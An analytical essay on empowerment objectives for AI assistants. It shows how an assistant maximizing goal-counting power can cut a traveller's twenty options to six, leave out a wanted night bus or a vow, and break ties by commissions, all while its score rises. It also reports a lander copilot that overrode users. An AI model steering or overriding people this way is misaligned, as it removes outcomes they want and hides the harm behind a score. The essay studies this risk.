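# How an assistant that maximizes human empowerment can steer people through menus, defaults and macros

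## What empowerment measures, and the person they assume

Empowerment measures how much the actions of an agent (an animal, a robot or a person) can determine what happens later. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers propose it as an objective for assistants. The assistant would act so that its user can bring about more outcomes, without trying to work out which ones the user wants.

A traveller whose flight has just been cancelled has twenty options, such as a later flight, a flight from the other airport, the train, the night bus, or a refund and a hotel. An assistant on her phone shortens these to a list of five. By the oldest measure of empowerment, she has lost exactly 2 bits. By a newer measure, which accounts for people choosing badly from long lists, she can gain empowerment even though she no longer sees fifteen of her options.

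### Helping without guessing goals

In most work on AI assistance, the assistant infers a person's goal or reward from their behaviour and then helps them achieve it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) points out that people act in ways that do not serve their stated goals, may not know their goals, and change their minds. An assistant that optimizes a slightly wrong reward can then do harm. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) raises the more basic problem that different goals can produce the same actions, so behaviour may not identify a goal at all.

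An assistant that raises a person's empowerment doesn't need to infer their goal. If a heavy box blocks a corridor, the assistant can move it without knowing whether the person is heading for the kitchen or the front door. Myers and colleagues compare this to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions without prescribing how the child's life should turn out.

They also tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In all three kitchen layouts they report, their assistant scored higher than one that inferred rewards. The largest gap was 91 points to 39, but an assistant that moved at random scored 69 in that layout, so the result is weak evidence against reward inference in general. The "human" in these games was a program trained by imitation, and the method has not yet been tested with real people.

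Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) had already tested an older method, *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment), in what they describe as the first successful demonstration with real users. The 20 participants landed a simulated spacecraft in 33% of attempts with a copilot that received an extra reward for empowerment, and in 17% with a copilot that did not. The reward was a rough stand-in for empowerment, based on how widely the lander's final positions varied over random trial runs. In a separate simulation, goal inference still did better than AvE when the list of possible goals was short and correct.

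People sometimes want things that leave them with fewer options. In an example from Myers and colleagues, an assistant that maximized empowerment might work against a couple having a child, because they could then travel to fewer places on holiday. Heitzig and Potham offer only as a working hypothesis that an assistant with no information about anyone's actual goals can be both useful and safe. They also sketch a compromise, in which the assistant starts without that information and gradually gives more weight to the goals it estimates to be likely.

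### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the original measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a single measure that would apply to any animal or robot without being redesigned for each task, and they noticed that many things worth having amount to having options. In Othello, the player with more available moves tends to be better off, and money gives a person more choices. But simply counting actions is too crude, because some actions lead to the same result and others have results that nobody can predict. So they borrowed from communication theory. They treated the action as a message sent and the later state of the world as the message received, and measured how much of the message gets through.

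Mutual information is that amount. It is what the received signal reveals, on average, about the sent one, in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question with even odds. For actions A and later states S,

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) · p(s|a) · log2 [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

where the sum runs over all actions a and states s, p(s|a) is the chance that action a leads to state s, and p(s) is the overall chance of s.

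Suppose a panel has four buttons, each wired to a lamp of a different colour. A person who presses all four equally often transmits 2 bits per press, because a bystander who sees only the lamp can tell which button was pressed. If the person always presses the same button, they transmit nothing, because the bystander already knows which one it will be. The mutual information between button and lamp therefore depends on the person's habits as well as on the panel.

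Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any pattern of pressing could achieve, so it doesn't depend on the user's habits. For this panel it is 2 bits. If two of the buttons are wired to the same lamp, pressing all four equally often gives only 1.5 bits, because that lamp comes on half the time. The capacity is log2 3, about 1.58 bits, which is reached by pressing so that each of the three lamps comes on a third of the time. Without noise, the capacity is always the logarithm of the number of distinct results, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. If every button lights a random lamp, the capacity is zero, because the choice of button doesn't affect which lamp comes on.

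Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as this capacity, taken from a sequence of n actions to what the agent senses at the end of it:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Because empowerment is a maximum, it scores a person's situation by the best use an agent could make of it, and it assumes that this agent has "free will" and can carry out any sequence of actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) states that the maximizing pattern serves only to score the situation, not to predict how the human will behave. The score therefore doesn't account for a person getting tired, misreading a label or giving up at the eleventh item. If the traveller's twenty options lead to twenty different results, she has log2 20, or about 4.3 bits, while the list of five gives her about 2.3.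 An assistant that maximized this number would have no reason to shorten the list for her convenience.

Measuring empowerment requires deciding which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues say this depends on what the agent senses. For example, turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling in the hands counts too. When an assistant scores a human's empowerment, whoever built the assistant's model of the world makes this choice, and a coarser model gives the same person in the same situation a lower score.

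The definition of empowerment doesn't include goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that maximizing it can leave a person unable to reach any of hers. In their example, a person has four possible goals and the assistant can set up the interface in two ways. In the first, she can operate seven toggle switches but can't reach any goal. In the second, the switches don't work but she can reach any goal she chooses with certainty. At each of three steps in the first setup, she can flip one switch or none, which makes eight options, or 3 bits, for a total of 9 bits of empowerment. The second setup gives her only about 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment chooses the first.

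### Effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues drop the maximization. Their effective empowerment is the mutual information between the actions the person actually takes and the states that follow, added up over time:

effective empowerment = expected value of Σ γ^t · I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is the person's action at step t, s_t is the state at that moment, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far into the future the measure reaches. The measure leaves out the maximum because an assistant in training can collect samples of what the person it is helping does, but not of what a more capable person would do in the same state.

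The measure therefore takes a person's behaviour as it is, with no theory of why they act that way. On the button panel, someone who uses only two of the four buttons, equally often, has 1 bit, and removing the other two would not change that. Someone who always presses red because she wants the red lamp has zero bits, even though she gets what she wants.

A theory of the person does appear in one theorem, which links the measure to what people want. The theorem assumes that people choose with Boltzmann noise (explained below), that their possible rewards are spread evenly over every state of the world, and that every state is reachable in the long run. Under these assumptions, high effective empowerment guarantees the human a minimum average reward, provided the measure is calculated far enough into the future. The even spread is a strong condition, which stranded travellers, for example,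 would not meet because most of them want to get home.

### Goal-counting power

Heitzig and Potham start from goals. A goal, for them, is any condition the world might satisfy, which they represent as the set of states where it holds. The assistant has a list of goals that the person might conceivably have, and forms no belief about which one she does have. For each goal g it computes C(g), the chance that she would attain g if she were pursuing it, with a discount for delay. Then it combines the chances:

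I = log2 Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all goals on the list and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1.

If a person can attain any of k goals for certain, and none of the others at all, the formula gives log2 k, so the four-button panel is again worth 2 bits. The exponent ζ matters when attainment is uncertain. Suppose one person can choose between two sure outcomes, and so has two goals, each attainable with probability 1. Another can choose between two coin tosses, each of which yields one of two outcomes, and so has four goals, each attainable with probability one half. With ζ = 1, both would score 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the first person still scores 1 bit, but the second scores 0. Heitzig and Potham derive ζ > 1 from an axiom that reliable control over fewer goals is better than less reliable control over more. They favour ζ = 2, partly because a person whose k outcomes are all pure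 luck then scores −log2 k, the negative of the score for full control.

To compute C(g), the assistant needs to know how the person would behave if she wanted g. It cannot observe this for goals she does not hold, so the designer supplies a model of her behaviour for every goal on the list. Heitzig and Potham count this as an advantage because, unlike channel capacity, the measure can then reflect human error, habit and expectation. However, its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the model.

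The error model they mostly use is the Boltzmann-rational chooser, a person who picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(option i) = e^(β·v_i) / Σ e^(β·v_j)

The precision parameter β (beta) sets how strongly differences in value affect her choice. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always taking the best option. If exactly one of k options gives her what she wants, with value 1, and the rest have value 0, she picks the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). With β = 2 that is 71% for four options and 28% for twenty. With β = 5 it is 89% for twenty.

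The decline with length follows from the formula, which gives each extra option a small share of the probability, however silly the option is. A real person can rule out most of a long list at a glance, sort it, or search it, but the simple chooser can do none of these unless the designer writes them into the values or β. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the theory, describes a somewhat richer person who follows habit with some probability and otherwise makes a Boltzmann choice, with a β that can vary between situations. A capacity-limited person is a modelled person of either sort, who errs or falls back on habit because she can process only so much when choosing.

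The designer's judgement also shapes the list of goals. Every goal counts equally, so a list that splits "get home tonight" into thirty variants but keeps "stay another day" as a single goal will skew the score towards the evening trains. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this risk and suggest treating every possible state as a goal as one remedy.

### The same panel, three numbers

The measures give different results on very small examples. The table shows each one for a single press on the four-button panel, with all four lamps on the list of goals, ζ = 2 and no discount for delay. Except in the third row, the person is equally likely to want any of the four lamps.

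| The person and the panel | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-counting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always presses the button for the lamp she wants | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| She errs, with β = 2 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.02 bits |
| She only ever wants red or green, equally often, and presses correctly | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Someone has crossed the wires, and she trusts the labels | 2 bits | 2 bits | minus infinity |

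In the second row effective empowerment stays at 2 bits because a mistaken press lights a lamp just as surely as an intended one. Only goal-counting power registers that she often gets the wrong lamp. The last row is a version of a result by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who show that an interface can deliver the wrong outcome for every goal while the outcomes reveal just as much as before about which goal the person was pursuing. In their two-goal example, crossing the connections takes the person from attaining her goal 90% of the time to never attaining it, and the information stays at 0.9 bits. (Goal-counting power falls to minus infinity because the logarithm of zero has no floor.)

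In ordinary settings, the measures partly agree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations in each, and ranked the situations by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with goal-counting power (computed at ζ = 1). The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. These environments favoured agreement because every outcome was a goal and the modelled person pursued each one without error.

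For an assistant's purposes, the two measures differ most when the modelled person makes mistakes. Heitzig and Potham prove that goal-counting power is never below empowerment for a perfectly rational person making one choice, with each outcome as a goal and ζ = 1. That guarantee fails once the person can err, and an assistant can then raise her score by making her choices easier as well as by giving her more of them.

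### How the score can rise while the person loses options

The assistant computes a person's measured empowerment from its model of her, so the score can differ from what she can actually do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their results concern the modelled human and apply to the actual one only as far as the model is accurate. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", meaning that training might produce a convenient but false model, particularly of human behaviour.

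If the assistant models the traveller with β = 2, its model gives her a 28% chance of finding the option she wants among twenty, and a 65% chance among five. An assistant that maximizes goal-counting power may therefore gain by cutting the list, and Heitzig and Potham derive a preferred menu length from β and ζ. They present the shorter menu as a way to avoid overwhelming people, and it does help a traveller who wants one of the five remaining options. But if she wants the night bus and it was cut, her chance falls from 28% to zero. The sum over goals still rises, because the gains on the five remaining goals outweigh the losses on the other fifteen.

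That happens even when the model describes her correctly. When it doesn't, she can lose by every measure except the assistant's. For example, she might have sorted the twenty options by arrival time and picked the right one nearly every time. In that case she had close to 4.3 bits of power before the assistant stepped in and has at most 2.3 bits afterwards, but the assistant records an improvement. A macro, a single command that carries out a sequence of steps, can have the same effect if it builds in choices she would have made differently.

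An assistant that maximizes empowerment can take away the outcome a person wanted and rate her as more powerful as a result. This can happen if the assistant controls which options she sees and its empowerment score rises when a choice becomes easier. The assistant doesn't have to intend it or tell her anything false. This conclusion is derived from published measures, and no published experiment appears to have caught an empowerment-maximizing assistant trimming menus in this way.

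## How hiding options can raise the measured score

An assistant that maximizes goal-counting power has a preferred menu length, which Heitzig and Potham work out in their Proposition 7. The assistant first picks a number k. The person then chooses between k actions, each of which leads to a different outcome, and every outcome counts as one possible goal. If she is Boltzmann-rational with precision β, the assistant will likely offer about

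k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would offer as many as it could, because its score, log2 k, goes up with every option it adds.

The result includes the word "likely" because Heitzig and Potham's assistant maximizes only softly, picking higher-scoring actions more often but not every time. They want this randomness because some actions will raise the score without empowering anyone. It makes a shortened menu less certain, but the highest-scoring menu is still the most probable.

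### Where the formula comes from

As before, the person picks the option she wants with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Each of the k goals adds p^ζ to the sum, so the score for a menu of k options is

I(k) = log2 (k · p^ζ) = log2 k + ζ · log2 (e^β) − ζ · log2 (e^β + k − 1)

The first term rises with k because a longer menu covers more goals. The last term pulls the score down because she makes more mistakes. The score peaks where these two effects balance, which is where its derivative with respect to k is zero:

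1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1)

Multiplying out gives k · (ζ − 1) = e^β − 1, which is the formula above. The formula is approximate only because a menu has a whole number of options. A discount for delay would lower every menu's score by the same amount, so it wouldn't change the best menu length.

The best length is very sensitive to β. With ζ = 2, the formula gives about 6 options at β = 2, 19 at β = 3 and 54 at β = 4.

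The best list length also depends on ζ, and grows without limit as ζ approaches 1. At ζ = 1, an extra option always raises the score, even for someone who makes a lot of mistakes. So human error alone gives the assistant no reason to shorten the list. The measure also has to reward reliability, as it does whenever ζ is above 1.

The axiom behind that condition reverses the Pigou–Dalton principle, a rule in welfare economics under which a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement. Heitzig and Potham keep the usual rule for comparisons between people, so that the assistant protects those with the least power. They apply the reversed rule to comparisons between a single person's goals, where it favours those she can already reach most easily.

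### Twenty options, cut to six

For the stranded traveller and her twenty options, with β = 2 and ζ = 2, the formula gives 6.4, and the best whole number is six. This example applies the formula without discounting and doesn't come from the paper.

From the full list of twenty outcomes, she picks what she wants 28% of the time. Summing 0.28 squared over twenty goals gives 1.57, and the base-2 logarithm of that is a score of 0.65 bits. From a menu of six, she picks correctly 60% of the time if what she wants is on it. Summing 0.596 squared over six goals gives 2.13, or a score of 1.09 bits. The shorter menu raises the score by two thirds, even though she can no longer attain fourteen of the outcomes. The formula counts all goals equally, so the score is the same whichever six the assistant keeps.

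She is also less likely to get what she wants. If she is equally likely to want any of the twenty options, there is a 30% chance that the menu includes the one she wants and a 60% chance that she then picks it, so her overall chance is 18%, down from 28% with the full list. This happens even though the assistant's model of her is exactly right. The score squares each chance, so a 28% chance counts for only about 0.08. Removing fourteen options therefore lowers the score by less than raising the other six to 60% increases it.

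The table shows the same calculation for four menu lengths and two levels of precision. "Success" is her chance of getting what she wants when she is equally likely to want any of the twenty outcomes.

| Options shown | Score at β = 2 | Success at β = 2 | Score at β = 4 | Success at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 bits | 9% | 0.95 bits | 10% |
| 6 | 1.09 bits | 18% | 2.33 bits | 27% |
| 12 | 0.95 bits | 24% | 3.06 bits | 50% |
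| 20 | 0.65 bits | 28% | 3.46 bits | 74% |

Now suppose the assistant has underestimated her β, which is actually 4. By the same measure, the full list was worth 3.46 bits to her and the menu of six is worth 2.33, so she lost 1.13 bits. Her chance of getting what she wants fell from 74% to 27%, while the assistant recorded an improvement of 0.44 bits.

The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. If her true β is 2 and the assistant assumes it is 4, the assistant keeps all twenty options. She misses the 0.44 bits that a menu of six would have added, but her chance stays at 28% instead of dropping to 18%.

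An assistant that doesn't infer goals will find it hard to correct its estimate of β. If the traveller picks the night bus, she may have wanted it or may have meant to pick the train, and her choice alone doesn't show which. Heitzig and Potham (2025) suggest estimating β from observations and point to research on measuring mental workload. But measuring how hard someone is thinking doesn't by itself show how often she picks an option she didn't intend.

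### The argument and the objections to it

The case for expecting this behaviour rests on four premises:

1. The score counts what the modelled person would attain.
2. The modelled person makes more mistakes as the list gets longer.
3. An outcome that the assistant removes adds nothing to the score, and its removal carries no extra penalty.
4. The assistant controls the list.

The assistant can raise the score by removing options if ζ is above 1 and the list is longer than the formula's best length.

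There is good reason to model people, and to do it accurately, because an option a person can't use gives her no power. If a timetable lists forty trains in a language she doesn't read, a measure that credits her with all forty is wrong. But in the example with β = 2, the model was accurate and she still ended up less likely to get what she wanted.

The premise about mistakes holds for the Boltzmann chooser by construction, but a real person who sorts or searches the list might do as well with twenty options as with six. Research on choice overload bears on this empirical question.

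Heitzig and Potham could reply that removing an option does carry a penalty. Their score rises strictly with the chance of attaining each goal, so removal always subtracts whatever the option contributed. In the example, though, each option contributes only 0.08 to a sum of 1.57. Under another of their axioms, adding an unattainable goal to the list leaves the score unchanged. This is sensible, since otherwise a designer could change anyone's score by listing impossible goals, such as reaching the moon today. But it also means that an outcome the assistant has just closed off counts the same as one that was never possible. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that their long-term power score not fall below its starting value, but that wouldn't prevent the removal here, because the score goes up.

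The assistant may not fully control which options the traveller can reach, because she can open the railway's website or ask at the information desk. If she is likely to do that, the night bus is still attainable, and an accurate model would give it a chance above zero. A "show others" button would have a similar effect. In the proof of Proposition 7, the assistant chooses between situations that offer different numbers of actions. Applying the result to hiding some of a fixed set of twenty options is a further step, justified only where the assistant is in practice her only way to reach them, for example because she is using a voice interface or doesn't know that the night bus exists.

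### Whether people choose worse from longer lists

Psychologists use "choice overload" for the idea that too many options make people less willing to choose, or less satisfied with what they chose. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes the best-known evidence, which comes from experiments by Iyengar and Lepper (2000). In one, shoppers at an upscale grocery store came to a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Of those who saw 6 jams, 30% later bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

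In another experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, people who chose from 6 chocolates rated their satisfaction with their choice at 6.3 out of 7 on average, while people who chose from 30 rated it at 5.5. Iyengar and Lepper then offered them a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part, and 48% of those who had seen 6 chocolates accepted, compared with 12% of those who had seen 30.

Later researchers had trouble repeating these results. Scheibehenne reran the jam study in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people and found no overload, and Greifeneder found no difference for chocolates. Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. On average, longer lists did no measurable harm. The mean effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means overload.

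However, about 68% of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance. Much of that came from a few studies with large effects, some positive and some negative. When Scheibehenne and colleagues left out the six highest and six lowest results, the share fell to 22% and the average effect was still practically zero.

These results are a poor fit for a Boltzmann chooser with a low β. The short lists in these experiments had 7 options on average and the long ones 34. With β = 2, the formula predicts that people will pick what they want 55% of the time from 7 options and 18% from 34. A drop that steep should leave many people disappointed. The effect also didn't grow steadily with the size of the longer list, though it should have if each extra option caused more mistakes.

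But the experiments mostly measured satisfaction, or whether people chose anything at all, not whether they picked the option they wanted. A longer list might cause more mistakes but also contain something better, and the two effects could cancel out. The main result of the jam study concerned people buying nothing, whereas the chooser in Proposition 7 always picks something. So these experiments test the premise only indirectly. A designer can't use them to justify assuming a steep decline for everyone, or to rule one out for some people in some situations.

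Whether people already know what they want seems to matter. In the analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues, expertise or clear prior preferences shifted the effect by half a standard deviation in favour of longer lists. For example, Chernev (2003) had people choose from 4 or 16 chocolates. Those who had an ideal chocolate in mind did better with 16 (an effect of −0.36), and those without one did worse (0.72).

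The amount of information to compare may matter too. Greifeneder and colleagues had people choose a pencil from a list of 6 or 30. The longer list caused no overload when the pencils differed in only one attribute, but the effect was 0.81 when they differed in six. Time pressure may also matter, but the evidence in this collection is thin. An unpublished study by Inbar and colleagues found an effect of 1.21 among people who chose chocolates in a hurry and 0.08 among people who didn't, with only 21 people in each condition. In a 2009 series of experiments that The Psychologist reported on, the only factor that increased overload was having to justify the choice.

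Chernev and colleagues (2015), in *Choice overload*, clarified these findings with a larger meta-analysis of 99 observations and 7,202 participants. They identified four factors that reliably change the effect of a long list: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the decision is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve by choosing. This makes the premise about mistakes more plausible, but only for particular situations. A single β for each person would miss most of this variation, because it stays the same whatever she is choosing and however well she knows her preferences.

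If the traveller knows she has to be home tonight, she resembles the people who do well with a long list. If she has no idea what she wants and the desk closes in five minutes, a short menu may well help her. The assistant would need to know which is true before cutting any options, but that depends partly on her goals, which it is supposed to work without knowing.

Evidence from shops also gives little support for cutting options by default. Scheibehenne and colleagues report that when retailers offered fewer different items, sales sometimes rose but in many cases fell or stayed the same.

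### The dilemma about modelling human limits

A designer could avoid the problem by going back to channel capacity, which ignores human error, but the assistant would then have an incentive to flood people with options. For example, it could turn the traveller's twenty options into two hundred by listing individual seats as separate results. Her empowerment would rise from 4.3 to 7.6 bits, but she would have a much longer list to read.

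Leaving human error out of the model causes other problems too. Heitzig and Potham show that an assistant with a model of mistakes will sometimes ask for confirmation before it carries out a command. Suppose a person choosing between two commands gives the wrong one 10% of the time and loses 1% of the value for each step of delay. By their formula, asking once raises her discounted chance of getting the right result from 89% to 96%, without removing either option. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask.

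If the designer ignores human limits, the assistant overloads people. But a model of those limits gives the assistant a reason to shorten the menu, because it can then count removing an option as help.

One objection in online debate about empowerment as a goal for AI is that a designer must specify what level of rationality the assistant should assume in the person it empowers. An ideal reasoner and an ordinary tired person need different things, and modelling how people fall short of ideal reasoning may be as hard as working out what they want. One reply is that the assistant should not model human irrationality and should rely instead on its own, better understanding of the world. A small child doesn't see the point of a fence at the top of the stairs, but it protects her from an injury that would take away far more options than the fence does.

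The example doesn't remove the problem. A perfectly rational child would never fall down the stairs, so the fence raises her empowerment only if the assistant expects her to make mistakes. But the reply does separate two kinds of error. An assistant can model people as misjudging where their actions lead, as the child does, or as choosing badly from a list they understand. A fence guards against the first kind of error by blocking an outcome that would close off many others. Proposition 7 is about the second kind, and taking the night bus barely limits what the traveller can do afterwards.

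The forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* takes the objection further. It argues that the better an AI can model someone, the less sense it makes to call her empowered, because her decisions and even her deepest desires depend on circumstances the AI could change. The post is about manipulation, not menus, and goal-counting power is still well defined for a very predictable person, since it measures what she would attain under each goal. But the worry does apply to an assistant that can predict what she will pick from any menu, because it has a detailed model of her mistakes and can decide what she ends up with.

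Making the full list easier to use could partly solve this problem. Heitzig and Potham note that the assistant has a reason to seek out situations where β is higher. Sorting the traveller's options by arrival time might raise β. In the example, if sorting raised it from 2 to only 2.22, she would pick correctly from all twenty options 33% of the time instead of 28%, and the full list would score as well as the menu of six did at β = 2.

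However, an assistant that can sort the list can also shorten it, and doing both raises the score. At β = 2.22, the highest-scoring menu has eight options and scores 1.37 bits, compared with 1.09 for the sorted list of twenty. Cutting options stops raising the score only when β reaches about 3, where she would pick correctly from the full list just over half the time.

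## Which options stay on the menu

For the stranded traveller, with β = 2 and ζ = 2, the menu-size formula gives a menu of six options out of twenty, but it doesn't determine which six. There are 38,760 ways to choose six options from twenty, and in this example every one of those menus scores 1.09 bits. The night bus is on 11,628 of them, so whether a traveller who wants the bus is offered it depends on something other than the score.

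### Why the menus tie

Heitzig and Potham build their measure on an axiom they call neutrality, which says that a person's power depends only on how many goals she can attain and with what probability, not on which goals they are. A 60% chance at each of six goals gives the same score whether the six involve trains or buses. The axiom follows from the decision not to guess what she wants, since giving trains extra weight would build in an assumption about her goals.

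The options that the assistant leaves out don't affect the score either, because under the unreachable-goal axiom each goal the person can't attain adds zero to the sum. A menu of six options therefore gets the same score whether the town has twenty options or only those six.

Another axiom, independence, helps make the score a sum with a separate term for each goal. If every option is its own goal, adding a sixth train to a menu of five raises the score as much as adding the night bus would.

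Specifying one of the tied menus takes log2 38,760, or about 15.2 bits, while the traveller's own choice from six options carries at most 2.6 bits. This comparison overstates the assistant's influence on her journey, because many menus can lead to the same trip. She takes only one of twenty journeys, so the outcome can reflect at most log2 20, or about 4.3 bits, of anyone's choices. But the assistant still decides which six journeys she can choose from.

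The tie is exact only because the example is simple. Each option leads to its own outcome, the list has one goal per outcome, all options are equally easy to carry out, and nothing after the journey counts. Dropping any of these assumptions can break the tie.

### Chance, code and commissions

The assistant that Heitzig and Potham propose would break the tie at random. It takes each action with probability proportional to 2^(β_r · Q), where Q is the long-term power it expects after the action and β_r sets how strictly it maximizes. Menus with equal Q are equally likely, so each of the twenty options has a 30% chance of appearing. Random selection still steers the traveller, though in no particular direction, because whether she can take the night bus depends on a draw rather than on what she wants.

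Soft maximization also changes the length of the menu if the assistant chooses among menus rather than among lengths. There are 184,756 ten-option menus, nearly five times the number of six-option menus, and each scores only 0.07 bits less than a six-option menu. If Q is simply the score, the assistant is more likely to show ten options than six unless β_r is above about 32. The full list is one menu among more than a million, so it would rarely appear. A designer can prevent the number of menus of each length from affecting the choice of length by having the assistant pick a length first, as it does in Proposition 7.

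An assistant that strictly maximizes needs a rule for breaking ties, and nobody may have chosen that rule deliberately. Many search routines return the first maximum they find. If the program checks the options in alphabetical order, the traveller may always see the bus to the other airport and never the train.

A second objective can also decide. The reward that Du and colleagues gave their assistant already has room for one:

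reward = original reward + c_emp · (human empowerment)

They intended the first term for general requirements, such as a robot's need to avoid collisions. A company could instead use it for profit or the time people spend in its app. When menus tie on empowerment, the first term determines which one the assistant picks, however small its weight.

Suppose the traveller's twenty options pay the booking site commissions of 1 to 20 euros. If she is equally likely to want any of them, and picks at random when the one she wants is missing, the full list earns the site 10.50 euros on average. A menu of the six best-paying options earns 17.50. Her measured empowerment is 1.09 bits with this menu, the same as with a random six, so someone who audited only the score would find nothing wrong. Cutting the menu to the five best-paying options would lower the score by only 0.02 bits. This may or may not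 count as manipulation, but the objective that was supposed to protect her does nothing to prevent it.

A second objective could also work in her favour. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham sketch an assistant that helps whoever it currently works for and uses the power score only as a constraint. If it works for the traveller, it would use what it knows about her to choose among the tied menus, but if it works for the booking site, commissions would again influence the choice.

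### Options that close off other options

Heitzig and Potham's assistant also considers the power a person will have later. Two menus that give her equal power today can therefore differ in value, because some options leave her more choices tomorrow. For example, a refund or a hotel room keeps the next day's flights open to her, while a non-refundable ticket to a distant city doesn't.

Keeping options open is often good advice, but an assistant that maximizes empowerment works against anyone who wants something that reduces her options. Du and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a goal inside a tunnel. In an open grid, a person who can take up to three steps can reach 25 squares, which gives her 4.6 bits of empowerment. In a tunnel one square wide, she can reach only seven squares, or 2.8 bits, so she has to lose empowerment to get to a goal there.

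They also saw the conflict in their lunar lander experiments. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the user and hovered instead of landing. They observed this in an actual system, although it controlled a spacecraft and not a menu.

A lifelong vow is a harder case than a tunnel, because a person can walk out of a tunnel. Suppose someone who has left her job asks an assistant for ideas, and one of twenty possibilities is to join a monastery under such a vow. After the vow she could attain only one goal for certain (0 bits), compared with any of four after each other option (2 bits). If the parameters ξ and η are both 1, Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure adds a penalty for each later moment of 2 to the power of minus the number of bits, which is 1 after the vow and 0.25 after any other option. If the assistant expects her to pick each of six options equally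 often, the average penalty is 0.375 for a menu that includes the vow and 0.25 for one that doesn't, so the assistant will tend to leave the vow out. Offering a version she can cancel at any time wouldn't solve the problem, because she wants to be bound.

The measure doesn't penalize every commitment. Heitzig and Potham prove that the assistant has reason to make binding commitments, since a person can plan better if she knows how it will react. Similar reasoning can apply to her own commitments. A bank lends her money for a house because she binds herself to repay it. If the assistant's model includes the bank's response, signing the contract can raise her score. The measure does penalize commitments she values for some reason other than the options they bring.

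Online critics of empowerment add the examples of tourists who take a submarine to the deep sea and environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree. One reply is to adjust how far ahead the assistant looks. Those who make it argue that the lander hovers partly because the horizon is short, since a craft with limited fuel must come down eventually and a pilot who lands safely has more options afterwards than one who crashes. But a longer horizon makes the vow look worse, because it includes more years in which the person has few options. With a short horizon, the vow would appear to remove few options, but so would a ruinous loan that she doesn't have to repay until next year. No single horizon handles all of these cases well, because whether a loss of options matters depends on what she wants.

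### Easy goals and hard ones

So far all the options have been equally easy to carry out. When they aren't, the score itself favors some over others. This follows from reliability preference, the axiom behind ζ > 1, under which shifting some chance of success from a harder goal to an easier one increases a person's power.

With ζ = 2, a 0.6 chance at each of two goals gives a sum of squares of 0.72. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.3 instead, the sum is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Her average chance is still 0.6, but her score is 0.32 bits higher. (The axiom itself covers only goals that start out unequal, but squaring has the same effect when they start out equal.)

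The assistant can go further and give up the hard goal altogether. If it raises her chance of reaching the easy goal from 0.9 to 1 and lets her chance of reaching the hard one fall from 0.3 to 0, the sum of the squared chances rises again, from 0.90 to 1.00, but her average chance now drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

Suppose the traveller can book the later flight with one tap but has to phone a foreign bus company to reserve a seat on the night bus. Her chance of getting the flight is 0.9, and her chance of getting the bus is 0.3. Dropping the flight from the menu would lower the assistant's score by 0.81 and dropping the bus would lower it by only 0.09, so the assistant would drop the bus first. It would also rather perfect the flight booking than help her with the phone call, because raising her chance of getting the flight from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19, while raising her chance of getting the bus from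 0.3 to 0.4 adds only 0.07.

People often want help with what they find hard, but an assistant with this objective is least useful to someone whose goal is difficult. It can't notice this unless it learns what the goal is. There is still a case for preferring reliable control, since an option that usually fails isn't very useful.

### Counting options, valuing them and comparing them

Economists and philosophers ran into a similar problem when they tried to rank opportunity sets, the sets of options open to a person, by how much freedom of choice each one offers. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that the only ranking that satisfies three plausible axioms is one that counts the options, a rule they themselves called "naive."

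Their first axiom is that any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, namely none. The second is that two options offer more freedom than either one alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which offers more.

The proof swaps options one at a time. The night bus alone ties with a refund alone, so adding the train to both shows that {bus, train} ties with {refund, train}. The train alone also ties with a hotel room alone, so adding the refund to both shows that {refund, train} ties with {refund, hotel}. So {bus, train} ties with {refund, hotel}, though the two pairs have nothing in common. The same steps show that any two sets of equal size tie, and that a larger set beats a smaller one.

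If a person makes no mistakes and has one goal per outcome, goal-counting power is the logarithm of the number of options, so it ranks menus exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's count does. Human error changes the best menu length, but menus of equal length still tie.

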